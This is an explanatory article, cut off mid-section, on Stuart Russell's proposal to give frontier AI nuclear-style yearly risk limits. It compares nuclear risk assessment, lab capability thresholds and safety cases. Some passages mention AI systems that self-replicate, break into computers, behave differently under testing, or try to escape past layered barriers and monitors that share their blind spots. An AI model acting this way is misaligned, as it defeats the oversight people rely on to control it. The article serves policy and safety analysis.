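# Stuart Russell's call for nuclear-style risk thresholds for frontier AI

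## How nuclear regulators set and check a yearly accident probability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that governments regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) roughly as they regulate nuclear power stations. A government would set an acceptable probability for each kind of serious harm, and developers would have to show that a system meets it before releasing the system. For human extinction, Russell suggests about one in 100 million per year. The proposal draws on a practice that nuclear engineers and regulators have developed since the 1960s. They express the chance of an accident as a yearly probability and compare it with a published level.

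Risk in this practice combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from an international safety standard. A limit on risk therefore has to name a harm as well as a probability. "One in 10,000" could refer to a melted reactor core, a release of radioactive material or a death, which are very different standards.

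The figure also needs a unit of exposure. Nuclear engineers use the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a single reactor would have a 0.4% chance of an accident over 40 years. A hundred such reactors would accumulate 4,000 reactor-years in that time, with about a 33% chance of at least one accident. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), US aviation regulators use the flight-hour instead, and limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

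### Limits, goals and designers' estimates

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two risk levels for each type of harm. Risk above the higher level is unacceptable, while risk below the lower level is broadly acceptable and inspectors stop pressing for improvements. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the guidance ONR's inspectors use, sets these levels at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year for any individual's risk of death from accidents. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, it sets them at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

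Most nuclear activities fall between the two levels, in a zone that ONR calls tolerable. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. It describes a tolerable risk as one that people live with for some benefit, on the understanding that the operator controls it and will reduce it further when possible. The idea goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did two years later (HSE, 1988).

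None of these accident probabilities is a legal limit. ONR treats its accident levels as policy guidance, although British law does set limits on radiation doses. The operator's legal duty is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". It must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove. ONR has no formula for "grossly", though for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. The duty still applies below 1 in a million. Above 1 in 10,000, ONR may still let an existing plant run if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk quickly and has a plan to reduce it later. Russell's rule is stricter in form because a system that doesn't meet the figure can't be released.

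The British framework is also being revised. In a consultation that opened in July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" to make clear that they direct inspectors' attention. It planned to publish the final text by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework after a government expert panel reported. Ministers had told the UK Parliament that the panel would review how regulators and industry interpret tolerability.

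The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on the risks people already face. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the two health objectives it adopted in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed converts these objectives into limits of 5 in 10 million per plant-year for prompt death and 2 in a million per plant-year for fatal cancer. These limits imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 a year for fatal cancers.

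Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation, so NRC staff use two simpler measures instead. Core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel, should stay below 1 in 10,000. The frequency of large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should stay below 1 in 100,000. These are also goals rather than licensing requirements, because the Commission decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to use such figures as requirements.

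A third American figure was the Commission's 1986 proposal that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The Commission did not define "large." According to NRC records, when the staff tried to define it, they found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission ended the effort in 1993.

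Designers' figures are often lower than regulators' goals, and the two are easy to confuse. The US industry set itself an objective of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage in new reactors. The Commission applauded this objective but declined to make it a requirement. Designers then report calculated results for plants that may not yet exist. For example, EDF Energy's *PCSR*, the pre-construction safety report for the UK EPR reactor, compares the designer's calculated risks with the British regulator's levels. According to the NRC, estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than those for operating reactors.

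A new US licensing route, Part 53, makes the accident-probability calculation more important but does not set the figure a reactor must meet. Applicants who use this route propose their own risk measures and objectives, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for lacking a single definition of "safe enough".

### How engineers calculate the figure

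A rate of 1 in 100,000 per year is too low to observe by watching one reactor, so engineers calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to operate, and estimate how often each would fail. They then combine the probabilities of the component failures in each chain of events that ends in a damaged core. The sum over all these chains is the core damage frequency.

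Take an invented plant that loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. It has two emergency generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If both fail, the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the calculation is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel in a common tank. The probability that the shared cause disables both is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The probability that both fail separately is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. Adding the two and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.000059, about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. The estimate has risen sixfold, and the shared cause accounts for 85% of it.

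A third identical generator makes the difference plainer:

| Invented design | Chance that every generator fails when needed | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators, independent | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two generators, 5% of failures shared | 0.00059 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Three generators, independent | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| Three generators, 5% of failures shared | 0.0005 | 1 in 20,000 |

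With the shared cause in the model, a third generator reduces the probability that all the generators fail by about 15%. An analyst who assumed independent failures would calculate a hundredfold reduction. Further copies would add almost no protection, so the plant would do better with a backup that uses different fuel and stands in a different building. The 5% is the hardest number in the example to justify, because simultaneous failures are rare and leave little data.

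The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted the first trial goals in 1980. According to the NRC, the committee thought it would be hard to show with very high confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, because earthquakes, sabotage and other events can cause several failures at once. It therefore set a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. The Commission later approved a figure of one in ten for containment failure after core damage in one class of new designs. Multiplying that by 1 in 10,000 gives a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a reactor's core is damaged and its containment then fails, without an analyst having to show that either barrier alone is that reliable. The multiplication is not valid if whatever melts the core also breaches the containment.

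The yearly accident probability excludes deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. ONR likewise holds that the risk of an attack planned by an "intelligent adversary" cannot be estimated numerically, and it makes its security decisions by qualitative judgement.

### From worst cases to probabilities

Regulators licensed the first power reactors without any of these calculations. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, postulated severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and asked whether containment and distance would protect the public. This put an upper bound on the harm from the accidents considered but gave no probability for them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion linking the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount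 of radioactive iodine it released. According to the NRC, though, there was no method for quantitatively assessing the common water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975.

The study drew heavy criticism. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. The accident began with a minor fault, which a stuck valve and operators' mistakes made worse. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe rupture that regulators had concentrated on. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic methods.

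The advisory committee asked for numerical safety goals that May, while acknowledging that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision. It was no more confident in 1987, when it wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". According to the NRC, the reasons included poor data, imperfect understanding of the physics and the inevitable incompleteness of any analysis. Incompleteness biases the result downward, because an accident that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total.

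The accident record allows a rough check. If 400 power reactors operated worldwide from 1979 to 2025, they accumulated about 18,000 reactor-years. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies about two core damage accidents in that time. There were three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011. Chance alone would produce three or more about a quarter of the time, so the record is compatible with that rate. The record is hard to reconcile with an average of 1 in 100,000, at which three accidents would have had a probability below 1 in 1,000. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents raises the total to five, because one earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, a shared cause of the kind in the worked example.

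This check covers the past world fleet, with its mix of designs and regulators, and provides little evidence about a new reactor. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, they would produce one such accident every 250 years on average. Accidents that rare can't be counted to check the figure, so confidence in it has to come from the analysis and the engineering behind it.

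### What a safety case adds to the number

Operators set out that analysis and engineering in a safety case, a format AI developers have begun to borrow. ONR defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. For the invented plant, the operator might claim that a loss of outside power will not damage the core. The argument would be that either generator can run the pumps and that no credible event disables both. The evidence would include start-up tests, fuel samples and a flood survey. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which step to challenge, whereas the figure of 1 in 100,000 alone does not show whether the analysis considered the shared fuel tank.

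A safety case also sets out how people must run the plant, including operating limits, maintenance and testing schedules, training requirements and expectations for emergencies. Where knowledge is uncertain, the operator should say so and make pessimistic assumptions. The operator must update the case as equipment ages or tests reveal something new, and review it comprehensively at regular intervals.

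Probabilities are one part of the evidence. ONR expects several barriers against an accident, independent where possible, so that a later one can compensate if an earlier one fails. The draft principles set a standard of "practical elimination" for the worst releases. The operator must show that the sequence of events is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. Showing that it is extremely unlikely requires engineering arguments as well as a low calculated frequency. Inspectors do not always need a detailed calculation for less serious matters.

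The safety case has firmer legal force than the numbers. A British operator must produce an adequate safety case as a condition of its site licence, and breaching a licence condition is an offence. ONR adds that writing the case does not by itself make an installation safe, because the operator must still do what the case requires.

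## Russell's argument for a limit of one in 100 million per year

Russell's 2023 statements to the US Senate called for AI developers to prove their products safe but gave no numerical risk limit. He appeared that July before a subcommittee preparing AI legislation. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he noted that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches on the principle that providers must demonstrate that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. Some AI developers might be unable to do that, and Russell's answer was "If that's not possible, so be it."

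Russell put the burden on developers because nobody understands how their systems work. For most of the field's history, researchers built AI from parts they had designed and could analyse, much as aeronautical and nuclear engineers do. Deep learning has since replaced that approach. Developers now train a network with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters by making quintillions of small changes to them, and the result is largely impossible to interpret. An engineer attempting a probabilistic risk assessment would have no list of components with known failure rates to start from.

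Russell argues that good test results are not enough to show that a system meets this limit. His research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. Tests against ordinary opponents would not have revealed this weakness.

Russell also told the senators that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Regulators could not require AI developers to follow an approved design either, as they do for standard nuclear plants. Developers did have methods for improving a system's behaviour after its initial training, such as having people rank its answers, but Russell compared these to reactors that "leak radioactivity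 continuously and explode frequently".

Russell therefore proposed some minimum requirements. A provider would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people. It would also have to build in a way of shutting down the system and all its copies. According to the hearing transcript in the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell said it would be "no excuse" for developers to object that language models have no notion of truth and that preventing such behaviour is too hard.

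By December, Russell wanted developers to provide evidence of safety before release. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI risk, he wrote that they should have to "demonstrate rigorously" to regulators that their systems are safe. He considered "safe" too vague to prove, so he asked at minimum for proofs that a system will not cross certain red lines, which are behaviours forbidden to any deployed AI system. His examples were self-replication, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defamation. He called these proofs necessary but not sufficient, since a system could avoid crossing every red line and still cause other harm.

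In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said regulators should define red lines clearly enough for software to detect a violation automatically. He said the red lines should be easy to defend in public, because he expected the companies to lobby hard against them. He also wanted a detector that users could not remove and an off switch, in case the proof turned out to be wrong.

### Two routes to the number

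Russell gave the figure of 1 in 100 million in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move to a for-profit structure. A questioner asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his reply. He began by saying that the risk should be comparable to, or lower than, the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and he thought the level people would accept was closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

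The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* reports that OpenAI's lawyers tried to block Russell's testimony as "dystopian". The trial judge disallowed testimony about extinction scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

A rough check supports the asteroid comparison to within an order of magnitude. The asteroid that wiped out most dinosaurs hit about 66 million years ago. One such impact in that time implies a rate of about 1.5 in 100 million per year, although a single event gives only an imprecise estimate and some people might survive an impact of that size. Russell would let AI add about as much risk as asteroids already pose, whereas under the NRC's goals reactors may add only 0.1% to background risks.

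His other argument starts from nuclear power. In December 2025 he told Damian Whitworth of *The Times* that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). Russell's meltdown figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's goal for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but it matches ONR's lower level for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

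Russell's limit depends heavily on his starting point. If he had made the same reduction from the NRC's goal, he would have arrived at a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The size of the reduction is also a judgement. Extinction would kill about 80 million times as many people as an accident that kills 100, yet Russell tightens the limit only by a factor of between ten and a hundred. The nuclear comparison is a reason to set a stricter limit for extinction than for a meltdown, but it doesn't determine how much stricter. The asteroid comparison gives more support to the specific figure.

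Both routes depend on a claim about who may accept the risk. Russell asked Whitworth who had given AI developers the right to risk human extinction "without asking us". In New Delhi in February 2026, he said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, 2026).

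Russell doesn't expect the main AI companies to impose a limit on themselves. He believes their chief executives would like to stop, but that if one company stopped alone, competitors would overtake it and its investors would replace its chief executive. One of these chief executives told him that governments probably wouldn't regulate until after a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

### A separate limit for each type of harm

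Russell wants governments to consider other harms besides extinction. At a summit in India, he asked them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. ONR's levels for nuclear accidents also vary with the type of harm.

In January 2026, Russell compared acceptable rates for two harms in a question session held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which he is president. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the session, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggested that an AI system impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month, while extinction called for a limit of about one chance in 100 million per year. The first rate is more than a billion times the second.

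The two limits would also require different evidence. A regulator could check a limit of one violation a month by monitoring a system and counting violations. For a service that handled a billion conversations a month, this would be a demanding standard of one violation per billion conversations. Evidence of meeting the extinction limit would have to come from analysis, as it does for very low reactor accident rates.

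A government would also have to decide whether each limit applies to all AI systems together or to each one separately. Russell speaks of an acceptable chance of extinction, which suggests a total for all the AI in the world, but his release rule applies to one system at a time. If 100 systems shared a total of 1 in 100 million equally, each would have to meet a limit of about 1 in 10 billion per year. If each system were allowed a risk of 1 in 100 million, 100 independent systems would together carry a risk of about 1 in a million per year.

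### Is AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous"?

By this limit, Russell told Whitworth, current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The risk estimates behind the claim come largely from the people building the technology. Whitworth lists 10% from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, 20% from Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In PC Gamer's version of the court testimony, Russell attributes the 25% to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which may be a transcription error for Amodei.

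These percentages are totals, while the limit is a yearly rate, so the two need a common unit. Suppose the yearly risk is constant. If *P* is the total risk over *T* years, the yearly risk *p* is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

For a 10% risk over ten years, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The yearly risk is about 1.05%, roughly a million times the limit of 1 in 100 million.

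| Total risk | Period | Risk per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1.05 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |

Russell's range matches a 10% risk spread over 10 to 100 years. His multiple is too low for the higher estimates and the shorter period. It would be ten times larger if he used one in a billion, the stricter end of his range of limits.

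Most published estimates don't show which row applies because they don't specify a time period. But in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). That estimate implies an average yearly risk more than a million times Russell's limit. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to harm others.

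Russell's arithmetic is correct, but it relies on weak estimates. He conceded in his testimony that he didn't know where the 25% came from, other than that it was a "best guess" based on the technology, the state of safety research and the likelihood of regulation. Asked again for a reliable method, he said the problem was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. Agreement among the guesses adds little evidence that they are right, because the people making them work in the same field and read one another's estimates.

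The guesses also measure different things. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25% as the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity, which could fall well short of extinction. On a 2026 podcast that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell said that company heads put the chance of extinction at "10, 20, 25, even 50%" if they succeed in creating AGI. Because those estimates depend on AGI being built, they don't directly measure the danger of the AI systems already on sale, the subject of Russell's remark to Whitworth. A constant yearly risk is also a simplification, because the danger would presumably be low before AGI existed and much higher afterwards.

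Still, the guesses would have to be far too high for AI to meet the limit, which allows a risk of only about one in a million over a century. Someone who put the risk over a century at 0.1%, a hundred times lower than Pichai's figure, would still be estimating about 1 in 100,000 per year, a thousand times the limit. The executives' guesses are too rough to show exactly how far AI exceeds the limit, but anyone who gives them even slight weight has to conclude that AGI built by present methods would fail Russell's test.

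Russell's rule doesn't depend on the guesses, because the burden of proof falls on the developer. He made this point in the testimony when he said nothing in the experts' remarks gave reason to believe the risk was anywhere close to 1 in 100 million.

### How a developer could comply

Companies reply that they can't make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems. Russell considers this a consequence of the technology they chose. In his 2024 talk he imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aeroplanes. When the breeders apply for certification, the regulator points out that in tests the birds eat their passengers or drop them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to return when they can prove the birds safe. Nobody would treat the breeders' failure to do so as a reason to abolish certification. In the January 2026 session,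 Russell suggested that training a giant black box might not be a feasible way to build AI systems that need safety guarantees.

The alternative is to make systems safe by design. Russell's 2023 testimony and 2024 talk describe several lines of research:

- *Assistance games* are mathematical models in which a machine must act in people's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. Because it might be mistaken, it has a reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off.
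- *Formal oracles* do nothing except choose the next valid step in a chain of mathematical reasoning. Their answers can only be true consequences of the information they receive.
- *Well-founded AI* consists of parts that engineers understand, combined in ways they also understand, so that they can analyse the whole system as they would a nuclear plant.

Well-founded AI comes closest to making a probabilistic risk assessment possible again, because it would give engineers known components to analyse. None of the three was ready to replace commercial systems when Russell described them. In 2024 he reported that researchers had begun applying assistance games to the video game Minecraft, and said that a substitute for ChatGPT was still some distance away.

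Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that seeks a checkable proof that a system meets a safety specification, or a proved bound on the probability that it fails to. For the red line against self-replication, the specification might say that the system must never copy its parameters to a computer outside its developer's control. Researchers would also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect computers, networks and the people who use them. A verifier would then check a proof that, within that model, no output the system can produce leads to a forbidden copy, or that the probability of one stays below a stated bound. A developer could present such a bound to a regulator much as a nuclear operator presents a core damage frequency, though the bound would be only as reliable as the world model.

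Proofs of this kind would not stop someone who ignored the law. Software is easy to copy and distribute anonymously, so Russell wants computer chips to enforce the rule. Only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips, and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars, so chip production gives governments a practical point of control.

His proposal builds on proof-carrying code, a technique that the computer scientist George Necula published in 1997. A software producer supplies a program with a proof that it has a required property. Before running the program, the computer checks that the proof is valid and applies to that exact program. Checking a proof is mechanical and comparatively fast, even when finding it is very hard. The user doesn't need to trust the producer, and no central authority has to approve the software.

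As a simpler first step, Russell suggests that chips check whether an authorised producer has cryptographically signed the software, as many web browsers already do. Chips could require full proofs later. Software companies could speed up the change by releasing new versions that run only on machines with the check built in. Russell acknowledged to the Senate that the switch would be a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users.

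The hardware check would suit red lines better than the extinction limit. A chip could verify a proof that a program never copies itself, if someone had defined copying precisely. Verifying that a program carries less than a 1 in 100 million yearly risk of extinction would require a proof based on a specification of extinction and a model of every way the program might cause it. Russell's figure sets the level such a proof would have to reach, but it does not supply the criterion, which he told the Senate in 2023 nobody yet knew how to write.

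## Why laboratories and sceptics doubt that such figures can be produced

Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI developers, who would have to meet Russell's limit, usually set capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards), whereas aviation and nuclear regulators set thresholds for the probability of harm.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

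In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead, and began to rewrite the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's existing framework required it to determine what Astra could do, whereas Russell's rule would have required it to estimate how likely Astra was to cause a given harm.

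*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes comparable commitments from two other developers. Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend to "acceptable levels". At Google DeepMind, internal councils would approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards prove inadequate. Because neither "acceptable" nor "sufficiently minimized" is a number, each company's leaders decide how much risk is tolerable.

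The main argument for capability thresholds is that a model's capabilities are easier to measure than its risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold most of the intelligence about malicious actors. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, though they support numerical risk thresholds in principle. Estimated probabilities would help a company set its capability thresholds but would not be the only consideration.

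People can doubt the numbers and still take the danger seriously. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quotes Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, on the chance of human extinction: "It's not zero." Ibrahim said anything beyond that was "just me guessing". She had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war.

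In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they were hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release.

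A safety case still needs a standard for the system to meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide what is unacceptable. The standard need not be a probability. For example, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026.

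If thresholds leave out likelihood, nobody can tell whether they are set at the right level. A company's thresholds for hacking and for biological weapons might correspond to very different levels of risk, in which case it would misdirect its safety effort. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold can be too strict if few people have the means or motive to exploit the ability.

Another weakness, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that developers often measure a model's added risk against a moving baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase would look small, but the risk would grow 2.6-fold overall. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety margins to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that users get around, but companies often omit these margins.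 The code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so it does not oblige developers to produce the kind of figure Russell calls for.

### How long a test would one in 100 million take?

Suppose a developer tried to demonstrate the figure by experience alone. If the chance of an accident is *p* each year, the chance of *T* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*T*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, an observer needs a clean run so long that a system with a rate of *p* would get through it only 5% of the time:

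e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

| Yearly rate to demonstrate | Accident-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's goal for core damage) | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's limit for extinction) | 300 million |

Three hundred million years is longer than the time since the first dinosaurs. Humanity has survived the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, but at the same level of confidence, four years of survival rules out only yearly extinction rates above 53%. Even that may overstate the evidence, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

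A popular model runs as many copies at once, but 300 million copies could supply the evidence in a single year only if each could fail independently of the others. All the copies have the same parameters and therefore the same flaws.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would make every copy act dangerously in some unusual situation, such as a war, and that situation has a 10% chance of arising in any given year. After one year without a disaster, the probability that the model has the flaw falls from 1% to 0.9%, whether the company ran one copy or a billion. The risk for the following year is still about 1 in 1,100, which is about 90,000 times Russell's limit.

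Developers also replace their models often, and a new model may have flaws that its predecessor did not. A model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly in ordinary use. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time or poorer tools than later users will, and that increasingly capable models can make the tests less accurate.

Nuclear engineers combine the failure rates of separate barriers because they can't wait 300 million years either, and an AI developer could in principle do the same. For example, a model might attempt something catastrophic once a year and be able to succeed only if three barriers all fail. If each barrier fails once in 500 attempts, independently of the others, the yearly risk is 1 in 125 million. Showing with 95% confidence that a barrier fails no more than once in 500 attempts would take 1,500 tests without a failure, or 4,500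 for all three.

As with the emergency generators, the difficulty is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If 1% of each barrier's failures came from a cause that disabled all three, the yearly risk would rise to about 1 in 50,000. A capable model trying to escape would be such a cause, since it would look for a way past every barrier. So would a blind spot that a monitoring model had acquired from the same training data as the model it watched. OpenAI describes its safeguards as defence in depth, with isolated environments during research, monitoring during internal use and protections against misuse after release. To estimate the probability that all such layers fail, a developer would have to justify a figure for the failures they share.

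### Extinction has no agreed reference class

An insurer can estimate the chance that a 60-year-old will die this year by counting deaths in a reference class of similar people. For extinction caused by AI, the choice of reference class practically determines the estimate. The probability is low if the class is major inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, and high if it is the other human species that disappeared as *Homo sapiens* spread. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has compared humanity's position under a more intelligent AI to that of chickens under humans. His comparison suggests loss of control rather than extinction, because people have taken control of chickens without making them extinct.

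Without a reference class, an estimator might turn to a tested theory or to forecasters with a good record. Koessler and colleagues say researchers poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail, and Ziosi and colleagues say there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. Forecasters' records can't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at one in a million. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the first would still give humanity about a 99% chance of surviving the next decade, so ten years of survival would do little to show which forecaster was right.

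Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that the people making these claims have not said clearly what they are estimating. He treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The hazard is the dangerous event, the exposure is what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. In one common scenario, someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. Benthall replies that the hazard in this case is the virus, and whether any virus could do this is a question for biologists. If such a virus is feasible, someone might eventually design it without AI, so AI would only make this happen sooner. Benthall supports AI regulation, but he thinks this scenario is a reason to strengthen public health institutions too.

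A yearly limit can partly address this objection. If AI brought a lethal virus forward by 50 years, it would raise the risk in each of those years, and the limit would apply to that increase. Koessler and colleagues recommend this kind of measure where AI worsens an existing danger. Someone would still have to estimate how dangerous the world would be without AI.

Breaking a scenario into steps makes an estimate easier to examine, though not necessarily accurate. If experts estimate the probabilities of five steps and each figure is three times too low, their product is 243 times too low. Readers given only that final number would not see the uncertainty. Companies would also have a motive to choose low figures, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require outside assessors and give each assessor only one step to estimate. For a biological attack, separate people might estimate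 the chances that an attacker conceives the plan, acquires the agent, produces enough of it, prepares it for use and releases it.

For some harms, analysts already have data for this method. Ziosi and colleagues describe a procedure that researchers have applied to nine models of cyberattack risk. They choose representative attacks, divide them into steps and estimate how often they would succeed without AI. They then use AI models' test results to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the steps into an overall risk. Cybercrime is common enough to give analysts a baseline, but they have none for extinction. This supports Russell's idea of a separate limit for each harm, because a government could begin with the harms that analysts can measure.

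Russell replies that the developer should bear the burden of proof on extinction risk. That settles who should bear the uncertainty, but it doesn't give the regulator a way to tell a system with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million from one with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

### What a mathematical proof leaves out

Guaranteed safe AI would not need endless testing, because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those no tester has thought of. The doubts are about what a developer could prove and what the proof would apply to.

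A single parameter in a neural network may contribute to many behaviours, so engineers can't analyse the network part by part as they would a reactor. They can still treat the whole network as a mathematical function and prove that it has certain properties. For example, researchers have proved for particular networks and images that no sufficiently small change to the pixels will alter the label the network assigns. They could state that theorem because "small change" and "label" have exact definitions.

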